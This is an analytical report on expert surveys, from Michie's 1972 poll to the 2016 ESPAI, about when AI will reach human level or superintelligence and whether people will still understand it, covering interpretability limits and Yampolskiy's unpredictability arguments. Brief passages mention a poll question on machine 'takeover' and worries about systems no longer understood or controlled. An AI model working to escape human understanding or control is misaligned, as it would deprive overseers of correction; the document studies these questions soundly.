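# Surveys of AI researchers on when AI will exceed human understanding, and how far their dates differ

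## What the surveys ask, and what it means not to understand an AI system

Since 1972, researchers have polled one another on when machines will match or surpass people at intellectual work. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts writes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. According to its methodology *FAQ*, it asks them almost the same questions each time to track how opinion changes.

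A claim that experts expect AI to pass beyond human comprehension in about thirty years rests on polls like these, but it combines questions that pollsters have kept separate. Popular writing puts these questions close together. Hurt (2022), in *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind*, described the "singularity" as a point when technology irreversibly surpasses the capabilities of the human mind, reported that some scientists expect it within a few decades, and then cited surveys of AI experts. Surpassing the human mind concerns what a system can do, not whether people can still understand it. Searches of the web and of preprint archives up to October 2026 found no survey that asks for the year in which people will stop being able to understand AI systems.

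### Capability, predictability and explainability

"Beyond human comprehension" could mean that a system outperforms people, that people cannot predict what it will do, or that they cannot find out why it did something. These are questions of capability, predictability and explainability, and answering one reveals little about the others.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked its respondents about capability, predictability and explainability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results. On capability, respondents estimated when machines would do every task better than human workers. On predictability, they judged how likely it was that some AI systems in 2043 would frequently behave in ways that surprise humans. On explainability, they judged how likely it was that people could trust such systems to explain their actions accurately, and that users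 in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only the capability question produced a year. For the others, AI Impacts chose the year and respondents gave a likelihood, so the answers can't provide a date when AI will exceed human understanding.

A few sources do give dates for progress in explanation, rather than for AI exceeding human understanding. The 2023 respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, including one labelled "Explain AI actions in games" in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In aggregate, they gave it at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), a research agenda rather than a survey, includes the stretch goal that by 2040 every AI system should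 be able to explain its beliefs and its reasoning about specific cases. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints answers from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where participants estimated when people would understand the human brain well enough to simulate thought on a machine. No pollster seems to have asked a similar question about when people will understand AI systems.

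A chess engine of the older kind is a clean case of capability without mystery. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked ahead through moves and counter-moves, scored the positions it reached with an evaluation that its engineers had built, and played the move whose worst outcome scored best. The engineers knew every step of that procedure. Asked why the machine moved its rook, they could print the line of play it was considering and point to the score that decided the matter. They could not have done the same sum at the board, because Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions a second. (The example needs a hand-written engine. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, judges positions with a neural network that it trained by playing against itself, and nobody wrote down the rules by which it does so.)

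The opposite case, a system weaker than people that still resists explanation, can be very small. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that works on the theory of AI alignment, trained a family of tiny networks on simple puzzles and published them as a challenge. One of the networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* reads ten numbers, one at a time, and has to give the position of the second-largest. It keeps sixteen internal values, h, and updates them after each number x by the rule

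h(t+1) = ReLU( A·h(t) + b·x(t) ),

where ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. After the tenth number it multiplies the sixteen values by a further matrix, C, to get ten scores, and the highest score is its answer. A has 256 entries, b has 16 and C has 160, so the whole network consists of 432 numbers. It is right 95.3% of the time, on a task where a careful person would hardly ever slip.

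Anyone with a calculator and enough time can compute this network's answer exactly, but explaining why the network works is much harder. ARC found that some of the sixteen values track the largest number so far, and that others track the largest number with one of the inputs left out. Its researchers used that idea to build a different network by hand, which has 22 internal values and reaches 99% accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained network's values to those of the handmade one, and most of the eleven values they had not accounted for are densely interconnected. In this family of networks, the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

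How serious this is depends on what one means by understanding, and ARC's standard is strict. It treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from the weights alone, without trying out examples. For a ten-parameter network that compares two numbers, its researchers deduced an error rate of around 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. To judge "full understanding" in the strict sense, they also add up, in bits, everything surprising they had to check along the way (about 40 bits for the ten-parameter network) and ask whether the total exceeds the amount of selection that training applied to the network. Someone satisfied with a rough account based on running maxima might call the 432-parameter network half explained. Even so, the example is a problem for the thirty-year claim, because this network is hard to understand for reasons unrelated to being smarter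 than people.

If the question is about explainability, researchers already lack understanding. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar admissions. These statements come from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book campaigns against building superintelligence, which is a reason to collect such statements. ARC's difficulties with 432 numbers suggest that Gao was not exaggerating.

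### From a smarter machine to an unpredictable one

People who read a date for superhuman AI as the date when AI will exceed human understanding rely on the argument that a lesser mind cannot foresee what a greater one will do. The best-known image for this argument comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and described how writers who seriously tried to extrapolate technology had come up against "an opaque wall across the future". His essay already contains both parts of the modern claim, the thirty years and the limit to understanding, but they are one author's judgment, based largely on the trend in computer hardware rather than on a poll.

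In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even knowing its ultimate goal. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The general idea is called Vinge's Principle.

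To get from here to a date when people can no longer understand AI, one also needs a year in which machines become smarter than people, which the surveys seem to provide, and the assumption that people cannot understand what they cannot predict. Yampolskiy does not make that assumption. He writes that unpredictability is related to unexplainability and incomprehensibility but is not the same, and he argues for those two separately.

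The proof seems right, but it only rules out predicting *all* of a superintelligence's decisions. People might still predict most of them, or the easy ones, as a club player can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a piece. Yampolskiy grants this and adds that his result does not rule out statistical forecasts that beat chance.

The proof also depends on an unstated condition about time and tools. An engineer with Deep Blue's program, enough paper and an impossibly long life could work out each of its moves by hand. By the proof's logic, that engineer plays chess as well as Deep Blue, which is true in a sense but doesn't help when time is limited. People without a computer cannot predict the program's actions soon enough to use the prediction. With a computer, they can run a copy of the program and watch what it does. This works as long as the copy receives the same inputs as the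 original, which it often won't in an open environment.

Yampolskiy supports his case with known limits on computation, such as Rice's theorem, under which no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behavior. These limits apply however capable the program is. He also cites a discussion of how a system less competent than people overall could surprise them by searching among options that people have trouble exploring. Both points extend unpredictability to systems less capable than people, so it is less closely tied to when machines overtake people, which is all a capability survey can date.

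Predicting a system's moves is different from predicting the outcome. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know which move their program would make next, but could predict that it would try to win. When a strong engine plays an amateur, a stronger engine makes the next move harder for a spectator to predict but the result easier. Yampolskiy reprints several replies to Vinge that take a similar view. Nick Bostrom suggested that one might forecast a world run by superintelligences from the values of whoever builds them, and expected economic rationality to make the behavior of competing agents partly predictable. Michael Nielsen proposed starting with what the laws of physics exclude.

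Chess makes this reply look stronger than it is, however, because the rules fix what counts as winning and a move affects nothing off the board. Yampolskiy answers that in most real-world cases the goal itself may be known only vaguely ("make the world better"), and most of the many ways to reach a desirable result are themselves undesirable or unsafe. Knowing that a system will reach its goal does little to reassure people who care how it gets there. So outcomes can be predicted, but this is most useful where people have specified the goal well and the side effects are few.

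The argument that people can't understand an AI more capable than they are looks weakest when it comes to explanation, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a companion paper by Yampolskiy, treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it was correct. His own example is a chess engine that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing a forced checkmate in twelve moves. A player who would never have found the sacrifice can go through the possible replies and confirm that it works. He then understands the move, even though the engine plays better than he does and he failed to predict what it would do.

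Yampolskiy accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, but he worries that for some decisions both take more than the smartest human has. Proofs can be too long for anyone to read through, or too complex to take in. One can in principle rewrite any neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, which a person could read line by line without learning anything. His worry seems plausible for some decisions of some very advanced systems, but his argument doesn't indicate how many, or when.

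His other argument is that there is a tradeoff between an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. He imagines a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. The applicant would learn nothing from a list of all hundred facts and their weights, but an explanation naming only the two most important would be inaccurate, since the other 98 contributed and might have changed the decision. Yampolskiy generalizes this by treating explanation as lossless compression, which shortens a description without dropping anything relevant. Some descriptions cannot be shortened. There are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can give each N-bit string its own shorter code.

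The counting is correct, but it shows only that incompressible strings exist. Whether the decisions people care about are among them is still an open question. Yampolskiy considers the possibility that an AI might stick to decisions it can explain, and advises against it because those decisions would not be the best available. People might still prefer them. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of an explanation that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. Mortgage-scoring networks and people are already unexplainable by that definition, so it cannot mark a threshold thirty years away. Yampolskiy himself says this of people, who cannot explain how they recognize a face and who, in experiments on split-brain patients, made up reasons for their actions afterwards.

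### What the milestones require

The argument from superior intelligence applies to a system smarter than any person. Several of the survey dates are for less capable systems, and the surveys define their milestones differently despite giving them similar names.

ESPAI respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive. The core definition of HLMI already appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey. Müller and Bostrom used the same name for a weaker condition when they polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues used a third wording. AI Impacts has asked separately about "full automation of labor" (FAOL).

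| Milestone | Wording from | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| HLMI (2012–2013 poll) | Müller and Bostrom | A machine can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" |
| Human-level machine intelligence (2019 survey) | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Machines can do "every or almost every task" that people can do now |
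| FAOL | Grace and colleagues | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No agreed wording | Loosely, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work; each survey sets its own definition |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, as Müller and Bostrom quote him | An intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest |

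None of these definitions mentions understanding. A machine that matches a typical human in most professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition without being smarter than the people who study it, so Yampolskiy's proof does not apply to it.

The ESPAI definition of HLMI comes closer, since it requires machines to outperform human workers at every task. Taken literally, "every task" includes explaining AI systems to people, so machines that met the definition would do this better than any human interpretability researcher. People might still fail to follow the explanations, but expecting HLMI in a given year doesn't imply that explanation will fail that year, and arguably implies that the best explainers will exist by then.

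AI Impacts tells respondents to set aside aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". For HLMI, it also tells them to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. An HLMI forecast is therefore about what machines could do under favorable conditions, and many people might still have jobs after the milestone is reached. FAOL seems to be much the same event, but respondents have consistently dated it more than sixty years later.

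Müller and Bostrom coined their own definition. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" because existing terms would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups and opinions, and "human-level" because they found that it generates resistance. One expert still replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified what they meant by "most". They also asked about superintelligence, which they described somewhat differently from Bostrom's definition, as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Respondents gave the probability that it would arrive within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. The poll therefore gave no calendar date for superintelligence, the only milestone in it to which the argument about unpredictable minds would apply.

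When a survey gives a date, it is nearly always a "50% year", the year by which a respondent or group thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, each respondent named such a year, and the group's figure is the median of their answers. AI Impacts instead fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and takes the year when the average reaches 50%.

Journalists easily mistake the survey's probabilities for shares of respondents. The 2023 ESPAI gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Computerworld's *AI pros are increasingly uneasy* reported that 10% "fear" machines could surpass people at all tasks within three years, and that 50% see it as likely by 2047. If every respondent had given exactly even odds for 2047, the group's 50% year would be 2047, but none of them would have called HLMI likely by then.

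## Polls from 1972 to 2016, and where "about thirty years" comes from

The oldest known poll of computer scientists put human-level machines more than thirty years away. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American researchers working in or near machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to get a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published their answers as a graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) but wrote little about the method. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself.

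Müller and Bostrom read the graph's values as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 for 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. They labelled these percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, printed what appears to be the same data as a table, alongside their own study, in which AI experts estimated when particular AI products would arrive. Muehlhauser (2016) used that table in his review of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. He reports that 27% of respondents chose twenty years or less, 32% chose twenty to fifty years and 42% chose more than fifty.

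The median answer was fifty years, which meant 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observed that this is a longer wait than in almost every later survey, most of which gave thirty to forty years. She also cautioned that there was no option between twenty and fifty years, so someone who would have said thirty-five may have rounded up. The poll therefore cannot show whether the field expected human-level AI in thirty-five years or fifty, but it does show that few respondents thought it was close.

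*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) misdescribes Michie's poll as a survey of people attending a lecture series at University College London. Michie's article grew out of lectures he gave there, but he describes the respondents as computer scientists from two countries.

The same article describes an early worry, unrelated to the poll, that people could lose their understanding of machines. In June 1972 a working party met at Lake Como in Italy to consider how large information systems might develop. Michie reports its concern that city dwellers could come to depend on systems "which could no longer be fully understood or controlled". He had in mind networks that ran telephones, sewage, traffic, police and banking. Engineers would build them by extending ordinary computing technology and linking networks together, and would probably add automatic planning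 and decision-making later. The danger did not require a machine smarter than people. Michie suggested remedies including auditing procedures for programs, research on programs that understand other programs, and software to teach people how to use intelligent systems.

He gave no date for any of this. Powell (2023), who studied the Lake Como meeting, found that its ten participants predicted risks from machine intelligence but put off acting on them until an uncertain future when the technology would be more capable. Michie's poll asked about the risk of a "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming.

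### Small polls between 2006 and 2011

Muehlhauser knew of no further expert survey on human-level AI until 2005. He found that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to realize how hard the problem was, and that after about 1973 few discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility.

AI@50 was a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, held fifty years after the workshop that founded the field. Its organizers asked the audience multiple-choice questions and collected the answers through wireless voting devices. They did not publish the results but later gave them to Müller and Bostrom. Three of the questions concern a machine with all of human intelligence and what people would have to know about the brain to simulate human thought. In the table, "within 50 years" combines all the shorter options, including "today" where the organizers offered it.

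| What participants dated | Within 50 years | Later | Never | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 19% | 41% | 41% | 123 |
| People understand the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", well enough to simulate thought | 49% | 29% | 21% | 89 |
| People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 46% | 40% | 14% | 110 |

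Far more of the audience expected people to understand human thought within fifty years than expected machines to reproduce all of it in that time. These answers fit the assumption that engineers must understand thinking before they can build a machine that thinks. But people can train a neural network without that understanding, as ARC's 432-number network illustrates.

The votes are weak evidence about expert opinion. All the living participants of the original 1956 workshop attended, but so did a group of graduate students funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two of Muehlhauser's doubts, that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have taken "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. That reading would help explain why 41% said never. The questions also asked for the *earliest* date, not the year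 by which voters thought the odds were even.

The survey at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI-09) produced a median much closer to thirty years. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 participants on paper, without anonymity, and 18 of them answered follow-up questions by email. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2030 for a machine that could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test by imitating a person in conversation, and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The Turing test date was thirty-one years after the survey. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2020 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

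Despite the clear order of the medians, participants agreed little on which milestone would come first, except that superhuman AI would not precede the others. When asked to imagine $100 billion in funding (sometimes mistyped as $1 billion), they changed their predictions by only a few years.

Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011, this time anonymously, and got 35 replies, a response rate of 41%. They asked for the years by which respondents would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median 50% year was 2050, thirty-nine years away. That was ten years later than the typical date given for passing the Turing test at the 2009 conference, which many of the same people had attended. The gap could mean very little, because the samples were only 21 and 35 people and the questions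 were worded differently.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Critics of AI forecasts often complain that the predicted date always stays about the same number of years away. The mathematician I. J. Good's predictions, which Muehlhauser traced to their original sources, are a fair example. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1962 he expected machines to lead an explosive development in science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His milestone changed a little each time, but the waits were twenty, sixteen and twenty-four years.

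*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested whether this pattern is general, using a database of 257 predictions made since the 1950s. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with human-comparable abilities, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single median year. Most commonly, the predicted date was fifteen to twenty-five years away. They found no support for the idea that people predict AI just in time to see it before they die, which would mean that older forecasters predict shorter waits. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data, the correlation between age and predicted wait is practically zero (−0.017).

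Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, but this part of their analysis was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts, only one recording how each forecaster arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 predictions with that label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date, rather than only a hunch, would therefore count as a non-expert. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three other forecasters appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

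Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. The share that fell ten to twenty-five years ahead was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Another 23% of the other AI researchers' predictions were more than seventy-five years ahead. He called the data "incredibly sparse" but still saw a tendency to favour ten to twenty-five years in every group but the last. The tendency looks strong among people already committed to building or predicting general AI, and mild among the rest of the field.

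Such a database also has a selection problem. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of the individual forecasts in the AI Impacts version come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who think human-level AI is a century away have less reason to announce a date. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* page reports that surveys give median dates roughly a decade later than voluntary public statements, which is consistent with this.

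Polls avoid some of this problem by asking people who would not have volunteered a date. The median answers were about fifty years away in 1972, thirty-one in 2009 and thirty-nine in 2011, so the saying about a constant twenty-year wait poorly describes researchers' answers, though it describes people like Good reasonably well. Grace points out that the 1972 poll, with 63 respondents by her count, outweighs the eleven other predictions in the database from before 1980.

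### The 2012–2013 poll

Müller and Bostrom's poll is the likeliest source of the modern "about thirty years", partly because the number appears in it twice. They invited four groups, which they label PT-AI, AGI, EETN and TOP100:

| Group | Who was in it | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, in Thessaloniki | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
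| AGI | Participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks, in Oxford in 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living AI authors, according to Microsoft Academic Search | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

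The years are medians for HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's weaker sense, a machine that matches a typical human in most professions. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. For each probability, respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never".

The groups differed in their backgrounds and in why they cared about the answer. The PT-AI participants in Thessaloniki were mostly theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI participants believed that research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. The TOP100 were older than the average academic, worked mostly on technical AI, and were often based in the United States. Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted the PT-AI and AGI conferences, so participants in those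 two groups knew who was writing to them, which probably explains why they replied more often.

Pooling the replies gave the AGI participants a great deal of influence. They supplied 72 of the 170 answers, about 42%, and the overall 50% year of 2040 is exactly theirs. The other three groups gave 2048, 2050 and 2050. For someone reading the results in 2013, HLMI was twenty-seven years away according to the pooled median but thirty-seven according to the most-cited researchers. Müller and Bostrom summarize the result as 2040 to 2050, and "about thirty years" is a fair rounding of the early end of that range. (The 170 may also include some people more than once, since a reply from a person who belonged to two groups counted in both.)

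Respondents disagreed by much more than these medians suggest. The mean 50% year was 2081, forty-one years later than the median, and the standard deviation was 153 years. A few answers centuries away can raise the mean a lot, and nobody can offset them by choosing a year in the past. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of both the mean and the median. Only seven people ticked "never" for a 50% chance, so counting them as later than every named year would barely move that median. But 28 people, or 16.5%, ticked it for a 90% chance, so the overall median 90% year of 2075 is too early to represent everyone who replied.

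One result suggests that some respondents did not take the dates very seriously. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make people think about what it would involve. About 18% of respondents, or around thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven later ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, so more than twenty of those thirty must have either skipped that question or given a year for something they had just said no method would help bring about.

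One respondent, in a comment reprinted in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, compared HLMI to David Hilbert's vision of mechanizing mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel's theorem had been published. The respondent used the theorem to show that obstacles can be unexpected, but did not think it was a barrier to AI.

### The people who did not reply

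Nearly seven in ten of the people invited did not respond. Müller and Bostrom worried that these would be the researchers who thought HLMI unlikely or a confused idea. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, wrote to them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided.

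To find out whether Dreyfus was typical, they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the TOP100 expected HLMI much *earlier* than their group. Taking the differences Müller and Bostrom report from the group's averages, the pair put an even chance at about 2025. The one from PT-AI gave a 50% year later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. (The two differences printed for this person imply 2103 and 2083, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

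Müller and Bostrom admitted that the sample was tiny, but concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later date. That's correct, but the check was unlikely to find any, because 25 of the 28 non-respondents they asked again still refused, and people with Dreyfus's view had the strongest reason to refuse. A better argument against a large bias is that the TOP100 and the Greek association gave the same 50% year, even though their response rates were 29% and 10%. Even that comparison wouldn't reveal a bias that affected both groups equally.

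### The wait for HLMI and the step to superintelligence

The other thirty-year figure in Müller and Bostrom's poll comes from a question about how long it would take to get from HLMI to superintelligence. The median answers were a 10% chance of two years or less and a 75% chance of thirty years or less.

Müller and Bostrom chose the thirty-year figure for this step when they wrote the questionnaire, and respondents attached a probability to it. It is an outer limit on the wait, counted from an event that has not happened yet. According to the paper's abstract, experts expect superintelligence "in less than 30 years thereafter". Without "thereafter", the sentence would mean superintelligence by about 2043, which is not what respondents said.

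The groups also differed more on this question than on the date of HLMI. The median chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was 90% among the AGI participants, 60% in PT-AI, 55% in the Greek association and 50% in the TOP100. The AGI participants again raised the pooled figure considerably, to 75%.

The medians do allow a rough estimate of the year by which superintelligence would be as likely as not. For any year T, one can use

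P(superintelligence by T) = Σ P(HLMI arrives in year s) × P(wait is at most T − s),

where the sum covers every year s up to T. Suppose that one person held all the pooled median views, and believed that the wait did not depend on when HLMI arrived. Take the chance of HLMI as zero in 2012, and draw straight lines from there through the 10%, 50% and 90% years, and likewise through the 10% and 75% points for the wait. The total then reaches 50% somewhere between about 2063 and 2069. The exact year depends on how much of the remaining 25% one assigns to waits just over thirty years. With the TOP100 medians, the total doesn't reach 50% until about 2080, if it gets there at all.

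This imaginary person is a simplification, because the typical answers to the two questions may have come from different people, but the size of the gap does not depend much on the details. By the poll's figures, an even chance of superintelligence was at least fifty years away in 2013, not thirty. "About thirty years" best fits the date for HLMI, but Yampolskiy's argument about greater minds does not apply to HLMI.

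### Etzioni's objection and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought that even these dates gave a misleading picture of expert opinion. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* (*MIT Technology Review*, September 2016), he criticized the data in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for relying on groups such as the Thessaloniki participants and the Greek association. He also reported his own poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title the association gives to leading researchers. He wrote to 193 fellows, and 80 replied.

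Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the fellows when people would achieve it. None chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose "in the next 10–25 years", 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered him that November in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that "more than 25 years" does not mean beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell was one of the fellows who had chosen that option, and he was among the best-known researchers warning about the danger. Dafoe and Russell also argued that Bostrom's case for concern did not depend on superintelligence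 being imminent.

Dafoe and Russell seem right about the dates. Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group gave 2050 as the 50% year for HLMI alone, so a typical member would also have chosen "more than 25 years" for superintelligence in Etzioni's 2016 poll, which meant after 2041. The two polls therefore mostly agree, though Etzioni's open-ended option is too broad to show whether the fellows expected superintelligence in 2045 or 2500. His results do count against reading the earlier poll as a forecast of superintelligence within thirty years, or by 2043, because only 7.5% of the fellows expected it by 2041.

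The 25% who said "never" are harder to reconcile with Müller and Bostrom's results, in which 4% ticked "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Some of the difference must come from the milestones, because a person can expect machines to match a typical worker and still doubt that they will far exceed the best human minds. Etzioni's format may also have contributed, because a respondent who thought superintelligence had a 30% chance of ever arriving could not say so and might have seen "never" as the closest option.

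Etzioni's poll did not ask about the threat mentioned in his title. Müller and Bostrom did ask about HLMI's long-run effect on humanity. On average, their TOP100 group gave a 60% chance that it would be good or extremely good, 13% that it would be bad on balance, and 8% that it would be an existential catastrophe.

### Experts and the public

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, compared specialists with non-specialists in a survey mainly about which occupations were at risk of automation. According to a summary by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, he got 200 replies from authors at two AI conferences and 101 from robotics researchers, who were either authors at a robotics conference or fellows of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Another 548 came from readers of an online article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players.

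The median year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in one expert group, 2065 in the other, and 2039 among the readers. So the experts expected to wait about forty-five years, and the readers little more than twenty. The experts also expected automation to threaten fewer occupations over the next two decades than the readers did.

The readers had chosen to read about an AI system beating people at something difficult, so they were not a sample of the public, and the article may have made rapid progress seem more likely. But if the difference is even partly real, it counts against the suspicion that AI researchers exaggerate how soon their field will succeed. The readers' date is within a year of the date given by Müller and Bostrom's AGI participants. Both of Walsh's expert groups gave dates more than a decade later than the TOP100 had a few years before.

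## The 2016 survey and its tests of question wording

Most earlier polls asked everyone the same question about human-level AI, so their results cannot show how much the wording affected the dates. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first ESPAI in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They gave randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of logically almost the same question, and the groups' answers differed by decades.

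The 2016 survey was sent to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted responded, or 21%. The survey took about twelve minutes, and respondents were paid. The invitation did not mention the subject, because researchers with strong views on the future of AI might otherwise have been keener to take part.

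No respondent saw every question. Most estimated when HLMI would arrive, and a smaller group estimated when FAOL would. Grace and colleagues later counted 259 responses on HLMI and 97 on FAOL. Half of each group received the fixed-years framing and the other half the fixed-probabilities framing. Each respondent also estimated when AI would be able to do four narrower tasks, drawn at random from a list of 32 that included folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel.

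In aggregate, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. They gave FAOL a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, which the paper's abstract rounds to 120.

Even the HLMI date was later than earlier polls had suggested. For this comparison, Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, used only the respondents who had answered in the older polls' format. Their median 50% year was 2057, while the earlier surveys she knew of ranged from 2035 to 2050. She found this surprising given the progress in machine learning since then, but less so because the new survey defined HLMI more strictly. She and her colleagues had changed the definition partly because they feared that respondents had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

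The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within thirty. The second figure matches the one from Müller and Bostrom's most-cited researchers. But in the full wording, given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), "vastly better" means "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that did everything about as well as people at a tiny fraction of the cost would qualify without being a superintelligence.

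### Naming the years or naming the probabilities

In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents wrote how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years framing, they wrote how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The last figure should have been 50, as it was for the other questions, but someone made a typing error. The paper gives the middle figure as 25, which also seems to be a slip.)

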